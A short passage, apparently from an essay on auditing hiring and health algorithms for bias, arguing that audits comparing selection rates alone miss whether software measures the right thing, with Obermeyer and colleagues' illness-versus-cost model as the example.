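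A gap in selection rates can also mean that the software is measuring the wrong thing. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, it selected more Black patients and also identified more of the sickest people. An audit that reported only selection rates would not show how that change differed from the employer's random choices. It would also need to compare the people selected with those left out on some measure of need or ability. Hospitals can sometimes get such a measure from medical tests, but employers rarely have one for the people they reject.
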